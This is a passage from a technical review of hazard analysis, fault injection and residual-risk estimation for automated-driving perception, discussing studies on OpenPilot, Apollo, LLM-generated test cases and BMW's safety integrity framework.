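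The HARA half produces one hazard, a set of ratings and one safety goal for each limitation. When the limitation is lack of efficiency, the hazard is that a slow response from perception keeps the car from braking or steering in time. Controllability is rated C3 because no driver could take over soon enough. The goal is to deliver perception results "within safety-critical deadlines", but no deadline is given. The goal for generalisation, reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen situations, is equally vague, so a test tool could not use either goal.

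The problem seems to be that the analysis starts from limitations of the software, whereas a HARA is meant to rate dangerous behaviour of the vehicle. A lack of explainability, for example, is a property of the software, and Pavlitska and colleagues themselves say that it is not directly hazardous. The resulting goals largely restate the limitations, so a lack of robustness leads to the goal of ensuring robustness.

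The TARA half is more concrete, because threat analysts have to describe what an attacker would do. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network perceive an empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate this as high impact, medium feasibility and high risk. In others, flickering lights slow perception down, or an attacker adds manipulated images to the training data. A tester could reproduce the sticker or the lights in a simulator fairly directly. The entries give a location and a form, but still lack the sizes and durations that a fault model also needs.

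Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The analysis gives a test team a list of areas to investigate, which is how they present it.

Clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety analysis of AI systems. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the analysis has to trace faults and AI errors to their causes and support measures against them. Its results can also lead to new requirements on data, design and tests, so the clause provides a route from analysis to testing.

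Ansys, a simulation software company, lists FMEA, fault trees and STPA among the techniques in scope. It also lists event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through the success or failure of each safeguard, and Bayesian networks, which link events by conditional probabilities. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), also on the list, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each output. For the object list, "no" gives a missed pedestrian, "more" gives a phantom object and "late" gives a delayed report. These are three of the six errors that Nascimento and colleagues injected at their intersection, so even a simple analysis can produce the outline of a fault model.

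Whether a tool could read the results depends on which technique the developer chooses and how they record them. For example, a Bayesian network is already a data structure, but an FMEA row is usually a sentence in a spreadsheet. ISO's 2024 draft covers numerical limits separately, in about a page on "metrics, measurements and threshold design" under clause 9 on safety requirements, so developers have to link the thresholds to the errors on their own.

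### Hazards below the lowest integrity level

All of this assumes that someone analyses the perception component. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that teams often skip components rated QM because they believe these can't cause a hazard. Their example is the hands-off feature from earlier, which the car wrongly offers when it isn't on a motorway. They rate unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore gives QM. They also assign S2 and C2 under ISO 21448, but that standard calls for a closer look whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, regardless of exposure.

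A hazard can fall outside the integrity levels because the situation is rare and still be harmful. The ASIL table supports this point better than the example does. Of the 36 combinations of S1 to S3, E1 to E4 and C1 to C3, 18 are rated QM. All 18 have severity and controllability above zero, so ISO 21448 would require an assessment of the remaining risk for each one.

The example is weaker. Its ratings total 6, so raising any one of them by a step would give level A. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know in which conditions the hands-off feature is safe to use, which is a reason to rate controllability C3. The HARA may therefore have been too lenient, in which case a stricter one would have revealed the problem without a second standard. Abbaspour and colleagues also assume "for the purposes of this discussion" that the remaining risk is too high, and offer no crash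 data or simulations as evidence. The example shows that a QM component can need further analysis, but not that this one is dangerous.

They then derive requirements, many with numerical limits, for the software that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. If a sensor delivers no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the software must give more weight to the others. If its confidence then stays below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds, the car must slow down and alert the driver. A test tool could use these requirements almost unchanged. For example, it could cut off the camera for 250 milliseconds and check the response. But unlike the 0.87 seconds in the pedestrian example, the 200-millisecond limit isn't derived from a speed, a distance or a hazard, so a car could pass the test and still react too late.

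Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At the required minimum of five results a second, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours, so the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 errors, while the second requirement allows one. The suggested risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the target is met only if no more than one in a thousand false classifications leads to an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the list as a proof of concept and propose to tighten the requirements if tests show too much risk, but they don't estimate how often a false classification leads to an undesired event.

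## Choosing which faults to inject from the hazard analysis

The fault "Pedestrian in the lane at 30 metres, absent from the object list for nine or more frames" is precise enough to inject. A tester still has to choose the street, the weather, the speed and the moment when the pedestrian goes missing from the list, and then do the same for other types of error in other parts of the system. Each combination of these choices is a different test, so the number of possible tests grows quickly.

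*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) counts the runs needed to try every fault in every frame of one simulated drive. Its list for Baidu's Apollo had 41 types of fault, such as a vanished obstacle or a throttle command at its maximum, and the drive had 2,400 camera frames. That makes 98,400 runs, which would take 615 days at nine minutes each. These faults each last only one frame. Trying every duration from 10 to 100 frames as well would add about 150 years.

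A hazard analysis should be a better guide to choosing faults from such a list than random selection, because it identifies which actions are dangerous in which context. The tester can wait for that context and then inject a fault that could cause the dangerous action, whereas many random faults will occur when the road ahead is empty.

### The OpenPilot experiment

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) made an early attempt to choose faults from a hazard analysis in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*. They applied STPA to OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and identified three hazards: the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, stops for no reason, or leaves its lane.

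They then drew up a context table. For acceleration and braking, it uses the headway time and whether the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. Headway time is the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's own speed, with a safe limit of two to three seconds. The table below is a condensed version.

| Headway time | Closing in? | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Yes | Accelerating, or not braking | Too close to the vehicle ahead |
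| Below the limit | No | None | None |
| Above the limit | Yes | Accelerating, or not braking | Too close to the vehicle ahead |
| Above the limit | No | Braking, or not accelerating | Needless stop |

Each context became a trigger for fault injection. For example, a car doing 60 mph (27 m/s) that is 50 metres behind a slower vehicle has a headway time of 1.9 seconds, so the first row applies and the injector starts to corrupt the data. The injector stops when the context no longer holds.

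The team compiled the fault library by hand. The radar faults included random errors, a ghost vehicle, an invisible vehicle and a total loss of data. Other faults falsified the car's speed, its steering angle or the detected lane positions. The team also prepared camera images with rain, fog, snow, dark blobs, blur, and altered brightness or contrast. The tool then generated the code for each fault and added it to OpenPilot's source. Three checkers, one per hazard, monitored each run, so the same hazard analysis supplied both the fault triggers and the test oracle.

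In every scenario, the car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle, which held its speed, changed it or stopped. Five scenarios with 1,128 faults each gave 5,640 guided runs. For comparison, the team injected the same number of faults into the same variables at random times. At about 4.5 minutes a run, each set of runs would take nearly 18 days on one computer.

| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
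| Faults injected | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per injected fault | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert to the driver | 402 | 877 |

Rubaiyat and colleagues count hazards per activated fault, and by that measure guided injection produces more hazards than random injection, though they say larger experiments should test this result. Random injection produces more hazards per injected fault, because in 1,962 guided runs the context needed to activate the fault never arose. Random injection also found more than twice as many hazards that OpenPilot gave no warning of, which are the hazards a driver is least likely to prevent.

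The rate per injected fault matters to a tester with limited time for runs, but the wasted runs are avoidable. Until the trigger fires, a guided run is the same as a drive without a fault, so one fault-free drive per scenario would show which contexts arise. Skipping the runs whose trigger context never arises would have saved nearly 150 hours, and a guided campaign that did this could have reached the 35.8%.

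That figure still overstates the method's advantage, because the two campaigns activated different mixtures of faults. Ghost vehicles seldom caused a hazard, and false distances from the camera never did, since the cruise control relied mainly on the radar. Guided injection activated only 25% of the ghost vehicles and 57% of the false camera distances. If it had activated all 5,640 faults and kept its hazard rate for each type, its overall rate would have been 31.4%. About two-thirds of its lead over random injection comes from this difference in mixture.

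Random and guided faults also differed in duration. A random fault lasted until the end of the drive, while a guided fault lasted only as long as its context. Longer faults normally do more harm, which favours random injection. But a guided fault that pushes the car towards the vehicle ahead maintains the context that triggers it, so harmful guided faults last longer than harmless ones. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate these effects.

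Results for individual faults vary a great deal. The table gives the number of hazards out of the number of activated faults.

| Fault | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the camera image | 130 of 140 | 135 of 200 |
| Snow in the camera image | 57 of 140 | 56 of 200 |
| Fog in the camera image | 0 of 139 | 1 of 200 |
| False lane positions | 539 of 540 | 470 of 600 |
| Random errors in radar data | 154 of 432 | 260 of 480 |
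| Vehicle ahead invisible to radar | 9 of 108 | 39 of 120 |
| Ghost vehicle on radar | 34 of 155 | 88 of 620 |

Guided injection did worse with two of the three radar faults in the table, even though its triggers use distance and speed relative to the vehicle ahead and so should help most with radar faults. The reason may be that those two faults ended sooner. With rain and snow, both methods found almost the same number of hazards in 200 attempts, and the guided rate is higher only because 60 of the guided attempts never started.

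The image results are also weak evidence about OpenPilot's own perception. Its vision software was not open source, so the team built a substitute lane detector that feeds hand-designed image features into a network with ten hidden nodes. Rain might affect a modern detector quite differently.

The experiment shows that testers can turn an STPA table into working triggers and checks, but not that doing so finds more hazards for the same effort.

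### Start time and duration

In a later experiment at the same laboratory, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) tampered with OpenPilot's throttle, brake and steering commands in CARLA, varying the start time and duration separately. Their context table in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* also included the distance to the edge of the lane, which the 2018 triggers did not use.

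| Start of the attack | Duration | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | 39.8% |
| Random | 2.5 s | 53.5% |
| Chosen by context | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | 26.9% |
| Chosen by context | Chosen by context | 83.4% |

The first and third rows differ only in how the team chose the start time, and choosing it by context did worse than choosing it at random. Context helped only when the attack could also last long enough. For acceleration attacks, Zhou and colleagues found that a hazard required both a start within a critical window and a duration of at least 1.5 seconds.

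The attacks in the last row also adapted their false commands to avoid detection. With fixed commands, as in the other rows, the rate was still 76.6%, so the adapted commands explain little of the gain. But these attacks could probably also last longer than the others. The adapted acceleration attacks took five seconds on average to cause a hazard, while no attack in the first three rows lasted longer than 2.5 seconds. A fair test of the context table would give both methods the same range of durations.

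In the running example, the injector therefore needs to know the longest detection gap the car can tolerate, as well as the trigger "pedestrian in the lane". Otherwise, it may restore the detection too soon to cause any harm.

### DriveFI and the safety margin

DriveFI, the tool that Jha and colleagues built, selects faults without any list of hazards. It calculates a safety margin for every frame:

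δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it hits something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at the strongest comfortable deceleration. DriveFI calculates the margin both along the road and sideways, and counts the lane boundaries as obstacles. A fault f is critical if

δ > 0 without the fault, and δ ≤ 0 with it.

In the running example, suppose the strongest comfortable deceleration is 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car needs 13.9²/6 = 32.2 metres to stop. With the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the margin is 7.8 metres. Suppose a fault then opens the throttle for one frame, which lasts 0.13 seconds at DriveFI's 7.5 frames a second, and the car accelerates at 3 m/s². Its speed rises by 0.4 m/s and its stopping distance by 1.9 metres. The margin is large enough to cover that increase, but a margin of one metre would not be. Jha and colleagues give a motorway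 example in which another car cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collide.

FADE has to drive a scenario to score a fault, whereas DriveFI predicts the margin and drives only the faults that look critical. It works in five steps:

1. It drives the scenario once without a fault and records the software's variables in every frame.
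2. For each frame and each fault, it replaces the recorded value of one variable with the faulty value.
3. It predicts the car's speed, heading and steering angle in the next frame.
4. It calculates the stopping distance from these, and puts the fault on a list if the margin is zero or less.
5. It runs the listed faults in the simulator, one at a time.

The prediction in step 3 comes from a Bayesian network. Its nodes are the software's variables and the car's motion in three successive frames. Its arrows follow the flow of data from perception to the wheels. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. The team fitted the weights to simulated drives with and without random faults.

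To represent a fault, DriveFI fixes a variable at its faulty value and removes the arrows leading into it, so the fault affects only the variables downstream. For example, if DriveFI deletes a pedestrian from the scene the car perceives, the network predicts that the car will keep going but does not infer that the street was empty.

The team applied the method to Apollo in three urban scenarios. It selected 561 of 295,200 possible faults, and 460 of these (82%) caused a hazard. A hazard was defined as coming within one metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or straying 0.8 metres from the lane centre. Pedestrian accidents made up 95% of the hazards. All 460 faults fell within 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when Apollo first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One scenario had no critical faults because no other vehicle was in the car's lane.

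Some of these results are surprising for faults that last a single frame. The median closest distance to an obstacle fell from 11.19 metres without a fault to 0.32 metres with one, yet a car at 50 km/h covers less than two metres in 0.13 seconds. The errors presumably had effects beyond that frame. For example, Apollo may have taken several more frames to detect a deleted pedestrian again.

Jha and colleagues report that the search took less than four hours, which is 3,690 times faster than the 615 days for an exhaustive test. But the four hours cover only the prediction, and simulating the 561 selected faults took another 54 hours. Those faults come from three scenarios, while the 615 days are for one. If the four hours cover all three scenarios, prediction and simulation together took 58 hours, compared with 1,845 days for exhaustive tests, which is about 760 times faster. That is still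 a large saving, although neither speedup accounts for the drives that supplied the training data.

The comparison with random injection is weaker. The team reports that 5,000 random injections found no hazards. If DriveFI's 460 were the only hazardous faults on the list, 5,000 random draws from it should have produced about eight. However, 2,400 of the random runs evidently flipped bits in a graphics processor, in tests of NVIDIA's driving software on motorways. The lack of hazards in those runs is little evidence of how random selection would perform on Apollo's list.

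Nobody knows how many hazardous faults DriveFI missed, either, because the team did not simulate the roughly 294,600 faults that the network rejected. Simulating a random sample of them would give an estimate. Hegde and colleagues did something similar when they tested low-ranked weight faults alongside high-ranked ones. The 82% is the share of selected faults that proved harmful. Like FADE's counts, it is not a failure rate, and any estimate of risk has to correct for the biased search.

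DriveFI does not use a hazard list, so it can check only for the two hazards built into it, collision with something ahead and departure from the lane. If a phantom obstacle makes the car brake hard, its stopping distance shrinks and the margin grows, so DriveFI would rate the fault as harmless even with a lorry close behind. The OpenPilot analysis listed the needless stop as a hazard and had a checker for it.

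Selecting faults by the margin also shifts attention away from perception. The throttle command accounted for 24% of the critical faults, the input to the controller that smooths the commands for 18%, and the type of obstacle reported after sensor fusion for 15%. DriveFI never selected the camera's own object classification. These results are useful for understanding Apollo, but a team responsible for the pedestrian detector would learn little from them about which of the detector's errors to fix first.

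### Test cases from a language model

The OpenPilot team wrote its fault library by hand, but recent work uses language models for part of that job. Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, start from functional safety requirements, which developers derive from the safety goals of a HARA. One of their examples requires the car to keep at least five metres from the vehicle ahead when its speed data is uncertain. The model identifies the vehicle speed sensor as the one to disturb, based on this requirement.

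The data set has 134 requirements, 97 about sensors and 37 about actuators. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 88% for telling the two groups apart and 97.5% for choosing the right sensors. F1 combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Choosing sensors may be easier than it sounds, since the model picks from a list of five and the requirement often mentions the relevant quantity. By contrast, a requirement such as "The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its lane" doesn't mention a sensor.

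The model's output gives only the location of the fault. The test engineer chooses when to inject it, and this timing can affect whether the system violates a requirement. On a test bench that connected a real control unit to a simulated petrol car, Abboush and colleagues delayed the signal from the accelerator pedal. The system tolerated the delay during the first 120 seconds of the drive but violated the requirement between 175 and 375 seconds.

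*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) automates a later step. An engineer supplies a driving scenario, written as a program in the scenario language Scenic, and specifies the fault's type, activation condition and severity. For example, the camera might drop 5% of its frames while the car overtakes. The 14-billion-parameter FaultGene model then rewrites the program so that the drive shows the effects of that fault.

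Yuan and Kurdahi used 600 combinations of scenario and fault to train the language model and kept another 200 for evaluation. They generated candidate test programs for the 600 and ran them with the driving software on an embedded computer. A second model compared videos of these runs with videos of tests that engineers had prepared by hand, and the system revised the candidates until they matched the engineers' tests. They then trained the language model on the corrected programs.

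| | Modular system, before | Modular system, after | End-to-end system, before | End-to-end system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the reference run (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Programs that compile | 68% | 96% | 71% | 94% |
| Compiled programs that finish a run | 81% | 93% | 74% | 90% |

"Before" refers to a language model that writes the test in one attempt without this training. Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of tests that ran to the end. For the trained model, this share was 89% on the modular system and 85% on the end-to-end system, up from 55% and 53%. The alignment score is less independent because it comes from the same video comparison that guided the corrections.

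The generated tests also reproduced the main trends in the hand-made ones. Overtaking suffered most from dropped frames in both, but at a 10% drop rate the car completed 62% of overtaking runs in the generated tests and 55% in the hand-made ones.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate a 72-fold reduction in preparation time, from 12 hours per type of fault to 10 minutes. For their example of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault, the total time falls only from 440 hours to 203, a factor of 2.16, because the runs take 200 hours either way. With 10,000 runs, their formula reduces the total time by only about 11%. The estimates leave out the hand-made tests that the training required.

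FaultGene relies on the engineer to choose the faults. It will not add low sun, for example, if the engineer never specifies it, and its input doesn't include which hazard a fault could cause. Its training also favours faults that do harm. When a fault had no visible effect on safety, the feedback could include a request for a more severe fault or a different activation time. A car tolerating the specified fault is a valid test result, but this procedure may treat it as a defect in the test.

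### Checking what the model generates

A language model can write a fault-injection program that runs but tests the wrong fault, or list plausible faults and omit an important one. Checking the faults against the hazard analysis can catch these errors, but not if a language model also wrote the analysis and nobody reviewed it.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models perform a HARA. The team collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force unintentionally, and compared nine models' answers with those of experts. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score for the integrity level, 0.261 out of 1, where rare levels count as much as common ones. It chose the correct level in 41.5% of cases, while the two experts who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations before settling their differences.

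In one case, which resembles the running example, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing from 40 km/h. The experts rated the situation as easily controllable (C1), which gives level B. The model rated it C3, which gives level D. That error was on the cautious side, but others were not. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of level A to C cases that the models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A tester who gives priority to faults with an integrity level would then drop about two in five of those cases.

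The models also tended to leave out road curvature, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic when they described a hazardous event. A fault injector needs these details to set up the scene. The benchmark doesn't cover perception, so error rates for missed pedestrians could be higher or lower.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard for STPA. Conventional software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or justify why none applies. For a planner that can brake, accelerate and steer, the four standard types of unsafe action give 12 slots, and the model can't skip any of them.

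This guarantees a complete table, but only for the controllers and actions on the list, and the model generates that list itself. The reasons it gives for leaving a slot empty could also be wrong, and the automatic checks test mainly for problems of form, such as vague wording and missing links. Human analysts can make the same kind of omission. The 2018 context table covered every combination of headway time and closing speed, but the variables that triggered the faults did not include the car's position in its lane, even though leaving the lane was one of the three hazards.

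## Turning injection results into estimates of risk

In a guided campaign, the tester injects every fault at a dangerous moment, so if 36% of the runs end in a hazard, that doesn't mean 36% of faults on the road would cause one. To estimate the risk, a hazard analyst also needs to know how often the fault occurs and how much of its time the car spends in the tested situation.

Crashes simulated during fault injection can be used to correct the severity and controllability ratings in a HARA. A HARA has no scale for how often a malfunction occurs, so a hazard rate belongs in a fault tree or in the evaluation that ISO 21448 requires. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE*, developers doing that evaluation estimate how likely the hazards from functional insufficiencies are, compare the risk with acceptance criteria they set earlier, and change the system if the risk is too high.

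### The hazard rate as a sum

The rate of a hazard h, in events per hour of driving, is

R = Σ r(c) · P(e | c, s) · P(h | e, s) · t(s),

where the sum runs over all causes c and situations s. The perception error that the cause can produce is e. The table shows where each factor could come from in the running example.

| Factor | Meaning | Source for a bit flip | Source for low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
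| r(c) | How often the cause arises | Chipmakers' measurements | Weather and route data |
| P(e \| c, s) | Chance that the cause produces the perception error | Flipping bits while the detector processes images | Running the detector on images with low sun |
| P(h \| e, s) | Chance that the error produces the hazard | Deleting the pedestrian from the object list in a simulated drive | The same |
| t(s) | Share of driving spent in the situation | Fleet recordings | The same |

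Fault injection measures the two conditional probabilities. It can't measure r(c) or t(s), which have to come from field data.

Testers sometimes calculate the chance of a perception error from a model instead of measuring it. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to trace how fog, rain and drops on the lens reduce the contrast and sharpness of a camera image. The model treats a contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 as too low for detection and one above 6 as normally sufficient. At each time step it draws errors, such as a missed car or two cars merged into one, and inserts them into the object list. This links weather to perception errors without rendering images. But the network is based on physical relationships and engineering assumptions and was not calibrated on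 data, so its probabilities are informed guesses.

Analysts can easily confuse the frequencies of occurrence and exposure. Under ISO 21448, "occurrence" is the chance of encountering the triggering condition, such as low sun. "Exposure" concerns the scenario in which the hazard can do harm, such as one with a pedestrian in the lane. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard's diagrams show occurrence as a fourth contributor to risk, but its list of terms doesn't define it. They add that exposure depends on the automated car. For example, a car that keeps long gaps will spend less time close behind other vehicles than the human drivers in the fleet data did.

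They also found no definition of "hazardous behaviour" in ISO 21448 or ISO 26262. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) ties the term to the results of performance indicators. This is workable, but it makes the hazard rate depend on the chosen thresholds. For example, a team that counts every approach within one metre will report a higher rate than a team that counts only collisions.

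### A worked example

Suppose pedestrians cross in front of the car ten times an hour, for about seven seconds each, so crossings take up 2% of driving time. A team injects a brief memory fault 1,000 times, always during a crossing, and in 360 runs the car fails to brake in time.

A fault that arrives at a random moment has a 2% chance of arriving during a crossing and then a 36% chance of causing the hazard. The probability that it causes one is therefore at least 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.0072. If the fault occurs once per 100,000 hours, the hazard rate is at least

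10⁻⁵ × 0.0072 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or one hazard in about 14 million hours. This calculation needs no separate figure for the perception error, because the team injected the cause and observed the hazard directly. For comparison, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives 10⁻⁸ per hour as the ISO 26262 requirement for hardware at level D. This one fault would exceed it about sevenfold.

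Low sun adds to the risk. Suppose 3% of crossings take place in low sun, and the detector loses the pedestrian for too long in one of every two million of those. That gives 10 × 0.03 × 0.0000005 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, about twice the contribution of the memory fault. The two terms total 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour. Making only the memory more reliable would leave two-thirds of this risk.

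The figure of 0.0072 also assumes that the fault is short. A flipped weight lasts much longer, and with ten crossings an hour the car will usually meet a pedestrian within minutes. The chance of a hazard is then at least about 0.36, or 50 times higher, and the rate rises to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. An analyst therefore needs to know how long a fault lasts before multiplying by the share of driving.

### Correcting for a biased choice of tests

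The factor of 0.02 is a simple case of reweighting, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose the tester runs n tests. The conditions of test i are xᵢ, and hᵢ is 1 if it ends in a hazard and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a hazard on the road is then approximately

P(h) ≈ (1/n) · Σ hᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where p is how often the conditions occur on the road and q is how often the campaign selects them. In the example, the campaign always selects a crossing, so q is 1 and p is 0.02. Each hazard counts as 0.02 of a hazard, and 360 × 0.02 / 1,000 is again 0.0072. The same formula corrects for a tester who favours long faults or wet roads, provided that the tester recorded how often the campaign selected them.

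It can't correct for conditions that the campaign never selected. The team injected no faults during the other 98% of driving, so those hours add nothing to the sum, however dangerous a fault might be during them. On this evidence, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0072 to 0.9872.

The team can narrow this range by injecting faults at random moments outside the crossings. Suppose it does so 1,000 times and sees no hazard. With 95% confidence, the probability in those conditions is then no higher than about 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The other 98% of driving then adds at most 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.0029, and the total lies between 0.0072 and about 0.0101. (The 36% has a margin of error of its own, about three percentage points either way.)

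This bound holds only if the runs are independent and represent the untested driving. The team would learn little about the rest of the city from a thousand repetitions on one empty street. With too few runs, one hazard can also dominate the estimate. If the team made only ten injections outside the crossings and one caused a hazard, that run would add 0.098 to the estimate, nearly fourteen times as much as the 360 hazards during crossings combined.

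Results from tools that search for harmful faults are harder to correct, because each new test depends on earlier results and the tester may have no usable value for q. The number of hazards found can still give a lower bound on risk. DriveFI found 460 hazardous faults, so the probability that a fault is hazardous is at least 0.16% if all 295,200 candidates on its list are equally likely.

### Simulation-aided HARA

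Earlier work used simulation to suggest hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) ratings rather than hazard rates. *SAHARA* (Barreto and Bachir, 2020) proposed a simulation-aided HARA. *Machine Learning-based Fault Injection for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Oakes, Moradi and colleagues, 2021) added a program that learns which faults do the most damage.

The test case was an adaptive cruise control with no learned perception, which has to slow the car when another vehicle pulls into its lane to overtake. The injected fault makes the reported speed stick at a wrong value. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, chooses that value and when the fault starts. It earns a higher reward when the car goes faster, gets closer to the vehicle ahead and crashes sooner.

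Oakes and colleagues then replay the worst faults in the CARLA simulator and classify the outcomes by fixed rules. For example, a collision force of at least 100 g for a hundredth of a second gives severity S3, and a time gap of less than half a second to the vehicle ahead gives controllability C3. Exposure is always E4 because they considered all three scenarios likely.

| Scenario | Without the fault | With the fault |
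|---|---|---|
| Dry road | S0, C1: QM | S3, C3: level D |
| Rain | S0, C2: QM | S3, C3: level D |
| Rain at night | S0, C2: QM | S3, C3: level D |

The whole process took about 20 minutes, including 13.5 minutes for the search. An engineer still selects the scenarios, the signal to corrupt and the type of fault, then watches the simulated crash and decides whether to accept the suggested level. Oakes and colleagues consider the engineer's involvement necessary, partly for legal reasons and partly because the simulation may not be realistic enough.

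The suggested levels are fairly crude. The controllability rules consider only acceleration and the time gap, so darkness makes no difference, although a driver would find it harder to react at night. Rain at night also gets the same exposure as a dry road. Because the program searches for the most damaging value, the S3 rating describes the worst stuck speed signal it found, while most stuck signals may do much less harm. This makes the method useful for challenging a rating that is too low. A search that finds no crash is poor evidence for lowering a rating, however, because the program may have missed the dangerous fault.

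### Risk from a shorter sensor range

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* (Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues, 2024) calculates risk for insufficiencies instead of faults. It describes an insufficiency at one of three levels of detail. An insufficiency can be generic, such as a shorter field of view, or specific to a technology, such as deleting all lidar points beyond a certain distance. It can also model one triggering condition, such as snowfall, in which case testers have to degrade all the car's sensors together, because snow affects the camera as well as the lidar.

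One experiment shortened the lidar's range in steps. The risk at each step is the product of the values in the three preceding columns.

| Lidar range | Chance of this level or worse | Chance of hazardous behaviour | Factor for harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 m | 0.135 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.012 | 0.00040 |
| 20 m | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.038 | 0.00070 |
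| 15 m | 0.0067 | 1.00 | 0.038 | 0.00026 |

The injection results are useful because they show that a limit derived from the study's safe-distance formula would have been much stricter than an 80 km/h test required. With the study's values for that test, the formula requires about 81 metres to a stationary obstacle, but the car showed no hazardous behaviour with a range of 45 metres. The formula assumes that the car accelerates during its response time and then brakes gently.

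The risk column is less reliable. It puts the highest risk at 20 metres, but that row differs from the 15-metre row only in how often the condition occurs. Those frequencies are e⁰, e⁻¹, e⁻² and so on, which looks like an assumed curve rather than weather data. A different curve could reverse the ranking. The frequencies are also cumulative, so the 30-metre row includes every case in the two rows below it. Adding up the last column would count the worst conditions three times and give a total about 40% too high.

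A second experiment added noise to the lidar data. At noise densities of 0.75% and above, the car behaved hazardously in every run, but it did not collide until the density reached 5.97%. The calculated risk is therefore zero below that density, which may be right only for the tested scenario.

### BMW's estimate of residual risk

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. For a sudden event, Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate by multiplying the rate of the scenario by the chance of hazardous behaviour, the chance of a collision and the chance of an injury. For a continuous task such as following a lorry, they replace the first two factors with the share of driving time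 and the rate of the hazardous behaviour.

One of their examples uses invented numbers for a vehicle stopped partly in the car's lane. Fleet data show one such encounter every 50 hours. If the car doesn't react, it will certainly crash, with a 10% chance of a death. To stay within a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car must fail to react in no more than one of every two million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure.

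The example design therefore has separate camera, radar and lidar channels, and the car brakes when any two of them request it. The team stages the encounter 1,000 times on a test track, and the channels miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The 0.1% estimate is lower than the 0.3% limit calculated earlier for a thousand runs without a hazard because it is an average over the possible failure probabilities, while the limit is a cautious upper bound. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 22 times too high.

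Treating the three channels as independent is also too optimistic, because a faster car gives all of them less time and needs more distance to stop. Werling and colleagues represent such links in a Bayesian network, draw 100,000 random encounters from it, and calculate the impact speed and chance of injury for each. They estimate 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, with a sampling error of about 20%. Human drivers in their example cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all scenarios, so the rate for this one scenario alone is about seven times as high.

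The developers then use the results to change the design. The risk depends mainly on the car's speed, and more accurate braking would hardly reduce it. Lowering the system's top speed would make it much less useful, and faster reactions from the sensor channels would cause more false braking. The vehicle blocking the lane usually comes from a congested lane alongside, so the developers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes. They can also move part of the risk budget from one scenario to another, or revise an integrity level they set at the start. Of the methods in this section, this one has the most complete path from test results back to the hazard analysis.

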